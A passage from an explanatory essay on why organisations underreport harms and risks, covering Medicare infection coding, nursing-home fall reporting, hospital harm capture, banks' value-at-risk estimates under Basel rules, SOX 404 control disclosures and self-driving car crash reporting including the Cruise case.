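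These rates leave out most infections because they cover only those that hospitals billed for. In a 2018 interview, *Coding Changes Limited Penalty Impact From CMS Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy*, Calderwood said that hospitals billed for an average of 750 hospital-acquired urinary catheter infections a year from 2009 to 2011. Infection prevention teams counted 20,008 in the year to June 2017. The second figure comes from a later period, uses different definitions and includes patients who are not on Medicare. These differences could explain part of the 27-to-1 gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

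However, the penalty cannot be the main reason for these missing codes. Hospitals billed for only 6,172 catheter infections of any origin in 2007, when using the code could only increase their income. Meddings suggested that nurses and billing staff were failing to pass on information.

### A penalty that almost nobody paid

The rule also cost hospitals very little. Medicare counts many secondary diagnoses, so if a patient with a catheter infection also had kidney failure, the kidney failure might keep the case in the better-paid group anyway. Calderwood and colleagues found that payment changed in only 5.7% of stays with a hospital-acquired urinary infection on the bill and 0.4% of those with a bloodstream infection. At the yearly averages of 750 and 6,800 such stays, that is about 70 stays a year nationwide.

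This makes it hard to accept Bastani and colleagues' well-known estimate that miscoding cost Medicare $200 million a year, or nearly $20,000 for each mislabelled infection. If payment depended on the code in at most 5.7% of cases, correctly coding 10,000 infections would have changed what Medicare paid for no more than 570 stays. Hospitals may have been more likely to relabel the infections that would have cost them money, which would raise that number, but probably not enough to support the estimate.

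As at Dallas, even a small penalty could encourage false entries if checks were rare. But a penalty that affects 70 stays a year gives hospitals almost no reason to spend money on preventing infections. Calderwood and colleagues concluded that the rule failed partly because hospitals rarely used the codes and usually marked the infections as present on admission, and partly because the codes rarely affected payment.

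### The larger penalty of 2014

CMS responded with a much larger penalty. Since October 2014, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program has ranked hospitals and cut Medicare payments by 1% for the worst-performing quarter of them. A hospital that receives $200 million a year from Medicare would lose $2 million. Because the programme ranks hospitals against each other, some always fall in the worst quarter, even if every hospital improves. For a hospital near the cut-off, one or two infections could decide whether it is penalised.

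The new programme uses the infection prevention teams' counts instead of billing codes. This makes it harder for hospitals to avoid penalties through billing, but a large sum of money now depends on the data that Lee and colleagues had used as a check on the first rule. Calderwood called for research into whether hospitals now dispute individual cases to improve their numbers without helping patients.

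*Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a 2025 debate between specialists, describes how the penalties led hospitals to build strong infection prevention programmes. The penalties also turned infections from clinical diagnoses into performance figures that hospital boards watch closely and that affect a hospital's income and reputation.

A hospital that adopts better tests may have to report more bloodstream infections, even if its patients are no sicker. *Non-Culture Diagnostics for Invasive Candidiasis*, a review of tests for serious fungal infections, notes that newer methods can give a positive result when a traditional blood culture is negative. This gives hospitals a reason to avoid the newer tests, but it isn't evidence that any hospital has turned one down because of the Medicare penalty.

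The penalty's effect on infections is also unclear. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* (2020) compared hospitals that treat many poor or uninsured patients with other hospitals. It found no significant difference in how their infection rates changed when the payment programmes began, but this comparison doesn't show whether the penalties reduced infections overall. The surveillance network also revised its definitions of several infections in these years, which can change the counts even if the number of actual infections stays the same.

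Bastani and colleagues warned that larger penalties might backfire by increasing the pressure to miscode. The penalties would also fall on the wrong hospitals if some report more accurately than others. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) wrote in a summary of their work that hospitals with higher reported rates "may actually be the better ones". Amy Edmondson's study of medication errors in hospital units had already made this idea familiar. Bastani and colleagues recommended audits of hospitals with suspicious coding and a national version of the strict states' reporting rules.

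### Falls that nursing homes report themselves

Nursing homes have more at stake in public ratings. On the Care Compare website, CMS gives each home one to five stars based on inspections, staffing levels and 15 quality measures. One of these measures is the share of long-stay residents (those there for more than 100 days) who had a fall with a major injury. The homes supply the data for this measure.

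If a resident breaks a hip and goes to the hospital, the nursing home has 14 days to complete a discharge assessment and another 14 to send it to CMS. The form asks whether the resident has fallen since the last assessment, and how many falls caused no injury, a minor injury or a major one. Major injuries are broken bones, dislocated joints, bleeding between the skull and the brain, and closed head injuries that affect consciousness. If the home learns only later that the hip was broken, CMS expects it to correct the form.

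The hospital meanwhile sends Medicare a bill, with one code for the broken hip and another for the fall that caused it. A 2025 report by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, compared hospital bills with the nursing homes' forms. The inspectors selected bills from July 2022 to June 2023 that showed both a fall and a major injury. They kept the patients whose nursing home had recorded a discharge within a day of the hospital admission, then checked whether the home's form mentioned a fall with a major injury.

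Of 42,236 such falls, the homes left out 18,369, or 43%. In a larger set of 42,864 falls that includes cases with other types of assessment, 1,911 people died during the hospital stay, according to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026). Hospital care for these falls cost Medicare and its patients more than $800 million.

| Group | Serious falls the home did not report |
|---|---|
| Published fall rate of 0–2% | almost two thirds |
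| Published fall rate of 5% or more | about one third |
| Five-star homes | 45% |
| One-star homes | 43% |
| For-profit homes | 45% |
| Nonprofit homes | 39% |
| Government homes | 33% |
| Short-stay residents | 54% |
| Long-stay residents | 27% |

The hospital bills are a good independent count because nursing homes don't control what hospitals write. However, the inspectors could not see falls that didn't lead to a hospital stay or that the hospital didn't code. The method might also blame a home for a fall that happened elsewhere, for example if a short-stay resident went home in the morning, fell that evening and was in hospital by the next day. Such cases could inflate the 54% for short stays, but long-stay residents seldom leave in this way, and homes still failed to report more than a quarter of those residents' falls.

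### Are homes with low fall rates safer?

The homes that looked safest were the worst at reporting falls. A large nonprofit home in New York reported only 3 of its 13 serious falls. Care Compare listed its fall rate as 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and gave it five stars.

HHS OIG concluded that low published fall rates are likely due to unreported falls rather than few falls. But the link between low rates and poor reporting is partly arithmetic, because published rates come from the homes' own reports, and a home that leaves out more falls will have a lower rate, whatever the reason. If every home had the same true rate and differed only in how much it reported, the homes with the worst reporting would always have the lowest published rates.

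The difference in reporting is also too small to explain the whole difference in published rates. If one home publishes a rate of 1.5% and reports a third of its falls, and another publishes 6% and reports two thirds, their true rates are about 4.5% and 9%. The first home looks four times as safe as the second in the published figures, and is still twice as safe after the correction. The calculation is rough, because the published rate covers long-stay residents and includes injuries that did not lead to a hospital stay. But it suggests that a low published rate is some evidence of safety, though much weaker evidence than a family choosing a home would assume.

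Star ratings as a whole seem more informative than the fall rates that homes report. When the inspectors calculated fall rates from hospital bills, they found higher rates in homes with fewer nurses and in those with fewer stars, according to *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a summary by the law firm AGG. Stars depend partly on inspections and staffing, which the homes' fall reports do not affect.

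Sanghavi and Chen, in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023), found a clearer sign that homes are penalized for honest reporting. Homes that reported at least 80% of long-stay residents' serious falls had better average ratings than homes that reported less than 50%, both for staffing (3.21 stars against 2.98) and for inspections (2.84 against 2.69). But they had worse ratings for the quality measures (3.52 against 3.69), which were largely based on the homes' own reports. The differences are small, but they fit the pattern one would expect if good homes lose stars by reporting more of their falls.

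### Why homes leave falls out

HHS OIG noted that nursing homes have a disincentive to report falls, but did not study why they failed to report them. Fear of a worse rating fits some of its results. For-profit homes reported less than government homes, possibly because for-profit homes care more about attracting customers.

Other results are hard to explain if homes were mainly protecting their star ratings. The fall rate for long-stay residents counts towards a home's stars, while the separate measure for short-stay residents is published on the website but doesn't affect the stars. One would therefore expect homes to hide more falls among long-stay residents, but they left out twice as many among short-stay ones. One-star and five-star homes reported almost equally badly. The share of unreported falls also ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, D.C., although CMS calculates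 ratings the same way everywhere. HHS OIG suggested that some states might train homes or inspect them better.

Ordinary gaps in knowledge could explain some of the underreporting, but not all of it. Staff fill in the form after the resident has left, and they may never hear that the hospital found a fracture. They are less likely to hear about a patient who stayed for two weeks than about someone who has lived there for years. But Sanghavi and Chen counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, when staff could easily have learned of the injury. Homes had still reported only 60.0% of 98,669 serious falls between 2011 and 2017.

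Sanghavi and Chen also found that homes reported 67.7% of severe pressure ulcers. Homes that were better at reporting falls tended to be worse at reporting pressure ulcers, whereas homes that simply hid bad news would have underreported both. Homes with more white residents reported more of their falls and fewer of their pressure ulcers. Fear of a bad rating does not explain that pattern, and the researchers suggested that institutional racism might affect how homes record injuries.

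Earlier studies that used the same approach found that nursing homes reported 58% of serious falls and 55% of pressure ulcers, according to Sanghavi and Chen. The latest overall figure for falls is almost the same, at 57%, but the figure for long-stay residents rose from 60% in 2011–2017 to 73% in 2022–23. The studies for the two periods selected cases differently, so some of this improvement may not be real.

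### What Medicare has changed

The obvious remedy is to count falls directly from hospital bills, and CMS has begun to do so. It had already started to revise the fall measure after a 2023 report by the inspectors found that home health agencies had failed to report 55% of serious falls. In July 2025 it published the views of an expert panel, which split evenly between two designs.

In the narrower design, CMS checks the hospital bill only if the nursing home has reported a fall. If the home reported no injury but the bill lists a broken hip, CMS counts the fall as one with major injury. In the broader design, CMS also counts falls that appear only on the hospital bill.

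The narrow design catches homes that understate an injury but not homes that leave out the fall altogether. It could even make reporting worse, because a home that recorded a fall as harmless would risk having it upgraded, and could avoid that risk by not recording the fall at all. Under the broad design, a home would gain nothing by leaving out a fall that put someone in hospital.

In August 2025, CMS gave the inspectors a description of the new version that matched the narrow design. The specifications it released in November use both bills and assessments to identify falls and major injuries. HHS OIG had warned that changing the measure could take years.

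CMS has also begun auditing some homes by comparing their assessments with their medical records. The rules also penalise concealment, at least in principle. If inspectors find false entries for three or more residents, and signs that the staff member responsible knew they were false, they should refer the case to HHS OIG as possible falsification. But inspectors visit about once a year and check only a sample of residents.

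Reporting falls can lower a nursing home's star rating, and it can now also reduce the home's Medicare payments. The fall measure for long-stay residents is now part of a programme that adjusts those payments, with 2025 as the first performance year and payments affected from 2027. HHS OIG recommended making the fall data complete and considering similar fixes for other measures. It lists both recommendations as not yet implemented and expects an update in January 2027.

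### Harm that staff do not see as an incident

Nursing-home staff know something is wrong when a resident leaves in an ambulance, but hospital staff often see what happened to a patient and don't regard it as harm. For instance, a patient may become confused after a sedative and recover the next day. If the nurses consider this a normal side effect, nobody files a report, even in a hospital that doesn't punish staff for reporting.

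HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm Medicare patients suffered. Administrators knew the reports were a poor guide to how often harm occurred but kept using them because they valued staff accounts of what had happened.

HHS OIG published a follow-up in July 2025, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Its investigators had already identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2018. In 2023 they asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these events, and 154 hospitals replied about 266 of them. The hospitals had failed to capture 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had captured 94 events, or 35%, and it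 was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%, so the share missed was between 49% and 65%.

The study that found 86% counted only incident reports, while the one that found 49% also counted events that hospitals picked up in other ways. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and systems that monitor patients in real time flagged 40%. The fall from 86% to 49% is therefore no evidence that staff have become more willing to report. In *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, HHS OIG described the results as "similar" to those of more than a decade earlier.

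Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Neither reason involves fear, but hospitals gave these answers to federal inspectors, and a hospital is unlikely to tell an inspector that its staff were afraid to report. Staff may also call an injury a known complication to avoid blame. The survey shows that narrow definitions of harm are common, but not how often people sincerely hold them.

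Hospitals were no more likely to record severe events than temporary ones, so the severity ratio, which revealed the problem at Network Rail, would probably not have revealed this one.

Fear may matter more when hospitals have to report events to outside authorities. State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, but they reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The hospitals knew about the other 10, although they may have misunderstood the rules. Fifteen events are also too few to give a reliable rate.

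Many of the events that hospitals recorded led to no improvements. The inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of the recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. In the repair model, this means c is low, so a higher reporting rate alone would prevent few incidents.

Protection from punishment does little to increase reporting of events that nobody regards as harm. HHS OIG instead recommended that CMS and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funds research on patient safety, work towards a common definition and classification of harm. Both agencies agreed, but HHS OIG lists the recommendation as not yet implemented.

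## Banks' risk estimates and companies' admissions of weak controls

Banks have to estimate how much their traders might lose. Regulators have long used these estimates to decide how much capital each bank needs, so a lower estimate saves a bank money. Between 2002 and 2013, large banks' losses exceeded their estimates much more often after the banks' capital had fallen. However, most of the evidence comes from the financial crisis, and in calmer years banks tended to overstate their risk. American companies face a similar choice when they have to disclose weak financial controls. Among companies that later corrected their accounts because of such weaknesses, only about a third had disclosed them in time, and lawsuits and dismissals were more common at those that had.

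### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, explains its purpose using the example of a bank that borrows $100 and lends it all to one person. If that person doesn't repay, the bank fails unless it has money of its own. Capital is expensive to raise, so banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like.

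Large banks also trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. They measure the risk of this trading with value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A bank with a value-at-risk of $50 million can expect to lose more than that on two or three days a year. The figure does not measure how much more it could lose on those days.

The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, introduced rules in the 1990s under which a bank calculates value-at-risk with its own model. The bank converts the one-day figure to a ten-day one, usually by multiplying it by the square root of 10, and then multiplies the result by at least 3. A one-day estimate of $50 million therefore becomes about $158 million over ten days and requires at least $474 million of capital.

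Value-at-risk raises the same problem as incident counts, because outsiders rely on it to judge a bank's risk and the bank itself produces it. Nobody can observe the correct value directly, but supervisors can compare the bank's estimate with its later losses. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is an excess loss (regulators call it an exception). A bank with an accurate model should have about 2.5 of them in a year of 250 trading days. A bank with many more was either unlucky or underestimated its risk.

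The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) attaches a penalty to this comparison. Every quarter, supervisors count the bank's excess losses over the past 12 months. Four or fewer put the bank in a green zone, where the multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the multiplier rises in steps, and ten or more put it in a red zone, where the multiplier is 4.

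### When a low estimate pays

Suppose a bank's honest estimate is 100, which requires capital of 300, but it reports 80. If daily results follow a bell curve, an estimate about 20% too low covers losses on 97% of days instead of 99%. The multipliers in the table come from the Basel Committee's text, and the chances follow from its calculations for a model with 97% coverage.

| Excess losses in a year | Multiplier | Capital on an estimate of 80 | Compared with 300 | Chance |
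|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 240 | −60 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 272 | −28 | 11% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 280 | −20 | 14% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 292 | −8 | 15% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 300 | 0 | 14% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 308 | +8 | 12% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 320 | +20 | 22% |

The low estimate saves capital until the eighth excess loss. It therefore lowers the bank's required capital in about 52% of years, makes no difference in 14% and raises it in 34%. On average, the bank needs capital of about 291. An honest bank would need about 305 rather than 300, because even an accurate model has five or more excess losses in 11% of years through bad luck. Understating risk by 20% therefore reduces required capital by about 5% over the long run. The saving is larger at first, since the bank needs only 240 until it has had enough excess losses to raise the requirement.

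The penalty is this weak because the Basel Committee designed the multiplier mainly to correct the estimate. Five excess losses in 250 days suggest that a model covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its estimate by about 14% to cover 99%, which is equivalent to raising the multiplier from 3 to roughly 3.4 (3 × 1.14). A bank that supervisors catch therefore faces about the same capital requirement as it would have with an honest estimate, so the concealment penalty K in the reporting inequality d < C / (C + K) is close to zero.

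The multiplier can even discourage a bank from correcting its estimate. After eight excess losses, a bank that goes back to reporting 100 needs capital of 375 until the old excess losses drop out of the count. If it keeps reporting 80, it needs only 300.

Supervisors have stronger powers than raising the multiplier. A bank in the yellow zone has to prove that its model is sound, and a supervisor can ban a seriously flawed model. The threat of a ban matters most for large understatements. A bank that reported 50 instead of 100 would have about 30 excess losses a year, but even with a multiplier of 4 it would need capital of only 200. Supervisors can also waive the increase in the multiplier for a bank in the yellow zone, because the Basel Committee did not want to punish bad luck, such as a sudden rise in market volatility, but a bank that has understated its risk can try to blame bad luck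 too.

### Do banks with less capital understate their risk?

The worked example treats capital as equally valuable every year. But a bank short of capital may accept a penalty later in return for relief now, because it hopes to raise money on better terms by then. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting does not allow for this difference in timing.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks behave this way. They collected each bank's value-at-risk and number of excess losses from the financial reports of large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks. They compared a bank's capital at the start of a quarter with its excess losses during that quarter, allowing for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that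 hit all of them.

Excess losses are a good measure for this purpose because, if a bank's model is accurate, they should occur on 1% of days however much risk the bank takes. If weak banks only took more risk, their risk estimates should rise too, and their excess losses should not become more frequent.

When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower (a typical amount of variation in the sample), it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues calculated that this corresponds to an understatement of about 20%, the same as in the worked example. In 2008, banks in the sample had to hold an average of $1.7 billion in capital against trading risk, which was only 4.1% of their core capital but about half of a year's dividends.

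A bank might also have more excess losses because its model is bad rather than because it wants to save capital. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared banks near the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three excess losses in the past three quarters can still expect to finish the year in the green zone, so it has a reason to estimate cautiously. A bank with four probably expects to enter the yellow zone anyway and has less to lose from another. The two banks' models are unlikely to differ much in quality.

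Banks with up to three excess losses in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. Among banks closer to the boundary, those with two or three averaged 0.50 and those with four to seven averaged 2.48. The researchers found no meaningful effect when they repeated the test at artificial boundaries, which supports their explanation.

This test is weaker than the size of the difference suggests, because only 24 of its 445 observations fell in the group with four to eight. Excess losses also tend to cluster, since a bad model in a turbulent market can fail many times in a row. With so few observations, it is hard to distinguish a sudden jump at the boundary from a steep rise around it. In the narrowest comparison, of 67 observations, the jump was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors, but the link between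 low capital and excess losses was significantly stronger above the boundary.

### The crisis and the calm years

The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was in trouble, which was when regulators most needed accurate estimates. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a bank with capital one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more excess losses. In the other quarters, the difference was about one excess loss.

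When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and allowed for differences between banks and quarters, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse provided fewer than a fifth of the observations but more than half of the excess losses, and UBS had 25 excess losses in a single quarter.

These results could mean that banks understate risk mainly when capital is scarce, as their incentives would lead them to do. They could also mean that some banks were unprepared for the crisis, so their models failed and their capital shrank at the same time. The researchers argue against the second explanation with several further tests. The effect remained when they dropped 2007, when the models first failed because of unexpected volatility, and when they adjusted for each bank's recent excess losses. It was larger at banks with bigger trading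 businesses, which could save more capital by understating risk. Estimates at banks with less capital also responded less to past market volatility, although the evidence for this was borderline.

These results make it likely that incentives contributed, but they do not show how much of the problem was deliberate. No bank in the data admitted lowering its estimate to save capital, and a model can fail in a crisis without anyone intending it to.

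In calmer times, by contrast, Canada's six largest commercial banks greatly overstated their risk. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 of the banks' trading days. If the banks' estimates had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them about 74 times, but this happened only twice. The high estimates presumably meant that the banks held more capital than the rules would otherwise have required.

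Begley and colleagues found the same tendency in their own pre-crisis data. From 2002 to 2006, banks averaged 0.09 excess losses a quarter, about a seventh of the 0.63 that an accurate model should produce. The average rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013.

Begley and colleagues suggest that banks in the green zone overstate their risk, even though a high estimate costs them money, because they want a margin of safety against the extra scrutiny of the yellow zone. If so, the penalty makes banks with plenty of capital too cautious and does too little to restrain those that are short of it. Some of the apparent caution may also come from how banks measure their results. The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that daily trading results can include fees, and that this fairly steady income can hide a weak model. A bank that loses $55 million on its positions but earns $8 million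 in fees reports a loss of $47 million, which does not exceed an estimate of $50 million.

### Lower estimates without false entries

A bank can lower its risk estimate without falsifying anything by choosing among several permitted methods. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova compared the methods that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019 with the risk that the banks reported.

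Banks choose how to simulate losses. Historical simulation applies past market movements to a bank's current positions, while Monte Carlo simulation generates a wider range of possible movements. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported about 10% more risk. Banks also choose how to obtain a ten-day estimate, and those that scaled up a one-day figure reported about 13% more risk than those that modelled ten days directly.

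The amount of past data made the largest difference. The rules required at least one year, and banks that used more reported about 50% more risk. After a calm year, a model that uses only the minimum includes no data from the last crisis. The rules allow this, but it resembles not looking, because the bank leaves out data that would have revealed a danger.

Banks with little capital were on average 30% less likely to make conservative choices, such as using Monte Carlo simulation or more past data than the minimum. The ten-day estimate was an exception, because these banks were also less likely to model ten days directly, and direct modelling gave lower figures.

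The softer methods did not lead to frequent excess losses outside volatile periods. This is a serious weakness in the Basel penalty, because a bank can save capital for years before a volatile period tests its model. In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, the later version of the study, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) report that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk even though they reported less of it.

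Some of these choices could have innocent explanations. Historical simulation is simpler to run and explain, and many banks moved to it during these years. A bank that is short of money might choose it because it is cheaper. The study therefore shows how banks could understate risk and which banks chose softer methods, but not why they chose them.

### What the current rules change

The Basel Committee has since replaced value-at-risk in the capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which reflects how bad those days are. Under the Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach*, a bank must calculate it as if markets were in the most damaging 12 months since at least 2007. A calm recent year therefore no longer lowers the capital requirement, so banks lose most of the benefit of the choice that made the largest difference in Mariathasan and colleagues'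 study. Banks must also model ten-day losses directly instead of scaling up a one-day figure, but they can still choose between historical and Monte Carlo simulation.

Supervisors still count the losses that exceed value-at-risk. The Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* sets the new multiplier at 1.5, rising to 2 as these losses accumulate. The revision halved both the basic multiplier and the penalties, so the proportions between them are almost the same as before, though Sizova argued that the smaller penalties could encourage banks to understate risk. If expected shortfall is 100, an honest bank needs capital of 150. A bank that reports 80 needs 136 after five excess losses and 150.4 after eight, so, as before, its requirement matches the honest bank's at about the eighth.

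The larger change is that supervisors now test a bank's value-at-risk in current markets but set capital using its estimate of losses in a crisis. Excess losses show whether the value-at-risk is too low, but they do not directly test the crisis estimate. A bank that underestimated only its crisis losses could have few excess losses until the next crisis.

Other new rules limit what a bank can gain or hide:

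- Each trading desk has to pass its own test. If it has more than 12 excess losses in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators.
- Supervisors count excess losses both on actual results and on what the bank would have gained or lost if it had not traded that day, and they use the higher count. Neither set of results can include fees.
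- If the estimate or the result is missing for any day, that day counts as an excess loss. A bank therefore gains nothing by failing to calculate a figure, which makes this a rare penalty for not looking.
- An "output floor" stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk weights below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give, as Mariathasan and colleagues explain.

It is unclear whether these rules will make banks estimate risk more honestly. Sizova studied an earlier reform, from 2013, that was meant to better capture American banks' trading risks. Afterwards, those banks reported less risk and had more excess losses. This suggests that stricter rules can increase the incentive to understate risk, and that the problem may not be confined to the crisis.

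Many banks may avoid the question by giving up their own models. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). A bank that does this can no longer lower its capital requirement by understating its risk, but the standard formula may fit its positions less well. American regulators have proposed softer terms for banks that use models but given no deadline for the change (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Risk managers expect a similar reform elsewhere to increase the use of models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

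### Admitting weak financial controls

A bank's risk estimate is tested daily against its trading results, but there is no such test for a company's statement that its financial controls are sound. Years can pass before anyone learns that the statement was wrong.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to assess its financial controls every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Managers must disclose any material weakness, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. For example, a company might let the same employee add new suppliers and approve payments to them, or fail to check that it records sales in the right quarter.

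A material weakness fits the definition of an incident, because it could cause harm even if no error has occurred yet. Disclosing one can lower the share price, make borrowing more expensive and embarrass the managers responsible. The law also punishes concealment, at least in theory. An executive who wilfully certifies a financial report, knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements, can go to prison for up to 20 years.

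Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts, withdrawing and correcting published figures, because of errors linked to weak controls. They checked what each company had said about its controls while the wrong figures stood. Only about a third had admitted a weakness, and that share declined over time. The others had told investors that their controls were effective.

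Companies were less likely to admit a weakness if they needed to raise money from outside, which fits the idea that they feared the consequences of disclosure. Larger companies and clients of the biggest audit firms were also less likely to admit one. Companies with new managers or a new auditor were more likely to, perhaps because newcomers can blame their predecessors. Companies in financial distress were also more likely to, although one might expect them to have the most to hide. Their weaknesses may have been more obvious, or their auditors may have been more careful.

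The decline over time may also be partly because auditors found fewer weaknesses after 2007, when the American audit regulator replaced its first standard for these reviews with a less demanding one. In that case, some weaknesses went unreported because nobody detected them, not because companies knew about them and kept quiet.

### Who was punished after a restatement?

In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) tested whether companies that had hidden weak controls fared worse after a restatement than those that had admitted them, as the law intended. The sample was again companies whose restatements were linked to weak controls. They found no evidence that companies that had failed to disclose their weaknesses suffered heavier penalties. Shareholder lawsuits, management departures and auditor changes were all more likely at companies that had disclosed them.

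The researchers suggest that admitting a weakness makes it harder for managers to claim later that they did not know about it. In an American securities fraud case, shareholders generally have to show that managers knew a statement was false or were reckless about it, and an earlier disclosure can help them do so. The disclosure could also help the company, since investors who had read about the weakness have less reason to say they were misled. The results suggest that the first effect may be stronger.

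For a company that expects to restate its accounts, this would make K negative. Suppose, using invented values, that the total penalty is 10 for a company that admitted its weakness and 8 for one that did not. K is then −2 and the threshold is 10/8, or 125%, so the company does better to stay silent even if discovery is certain. The study does not measure the penalties in this way.

### What the restatement studies can show about cause

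Both studies include only companies that restated their accounts, which can distort the reporting rate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies with material weaknesses, half admit them. Those that do come under pressure to fix the weakness, so only 4% of them later restate their accounts, compared with 12% of those that don't. A researcher studying the restatements would find 20 companies that had admitted a weakness and 60 that had not, a reporting rate of 25% when the true rate was 50%.

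The bias could also run the other way. An admission may lead auditors to examine the accounts more closely and find old errors, which would make companies that admitted weaknesses more likely to restate. The one-third figure is therefore good evidence that many companies failed to disclose weaknesses, but not a reliable estimate of how many did so across the economy.

Another difficulty is that once a company has found an error in its accounts, it is easy to identify the control that should have prevented it. Managers may not have known about the flaw at the time, although section 404 required them to look for such flaws.

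The comparison of penalties has a similar limit, because companies did not admit or hide their weaknesses at random. Those that admitted them may have had the most serious problems. If so, shareholders may have sued and boards may have dismissed managers because of the problems rather than the admission. Researchers can adjust for visible differences, such as the size of the restatement, but not for everything that directors and lawyers knew.

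The study also leaves out companies that admitted a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate. They may have avoided a lawsuit. A manager deciding whether to disclose has to consider both the chance of a restatement and the penalty that would follow it, so disclosure could still be the safer choice. The findings are fairly strong evidence that the law failed to punish silence more heavily than disclosure among companies whose errors came to light, though they do not prove that disclosure causes punishment.

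## Self-driving cars: crash reports and the Cruise case

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, was punished for withholding information, whereas companies that kept quiet about weak financial controls seem to have escaped heavier punishment. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street, and the company left the dragging out of its first two written reports to federal regulators. It later paid about $2.1 million in penalties for what it had withheld. It also lost its permits to run cars without drivers in California, partly for the omission and partly for how the car behaved. The crash was in the federal record from the next day, so the omission made it look less serious but did not change the number of crashes. American figures on self-driving cars can also mislead because companies partly decide what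 counts as an event and because better equipment detects more crashes.

### When a human takes over

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how often the software was "disengaged". A disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Taking over to park for lunch didn't count.

It is often hard to tell whether safety required a takeover. Suppose a test car approaches a double-parked van and the driver brakes because the car seems slow to react. The driver can't know whether the car would have stopped in time. The company can replay the moment in a simulation and, if the simulated car stops in time, decide that safety did not require the takeover. The company may well be right, but it built the simulation and has an interest in finding that the takeover was unnecessary.

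For 2018, Apple reported about 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 0.09. Waymo had far more experience and probably much better software, but a gap of nearly ten thousand to one is hard to explain by driving alone. The two companies were not required to use the same criteria for which disengagements to report.

A company can also lower its disengagement figure by testing on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in. Waiting longer improves the statistic but makes testing more dangerous. The measure also means little for cars with no driver to take over.

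### A crash counts if the company hears of it

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring crash reports in June 2021. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human keeps watch. A company must report a crash that meets certain criteria if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, crashes in which the system switched itself off a second before impact would not be counted.

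The duty to report begins when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice to include data from the car, customer complaints, news stories and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified them. But the definition covers only information the company has received, so a manufacturer whose cars transmit nothing after a crash may never have to report the crash.

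Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 crashes that meet the reporting criteria. One manufacturer's cars transmit data automatically, so it learns of 80. The other relies on complaints and learns of 20. If both report everything they know, the first appears four times as dangerous. The second therefore has a reason not to improve its equipment, because it would then learn of more crashes that it has to report.

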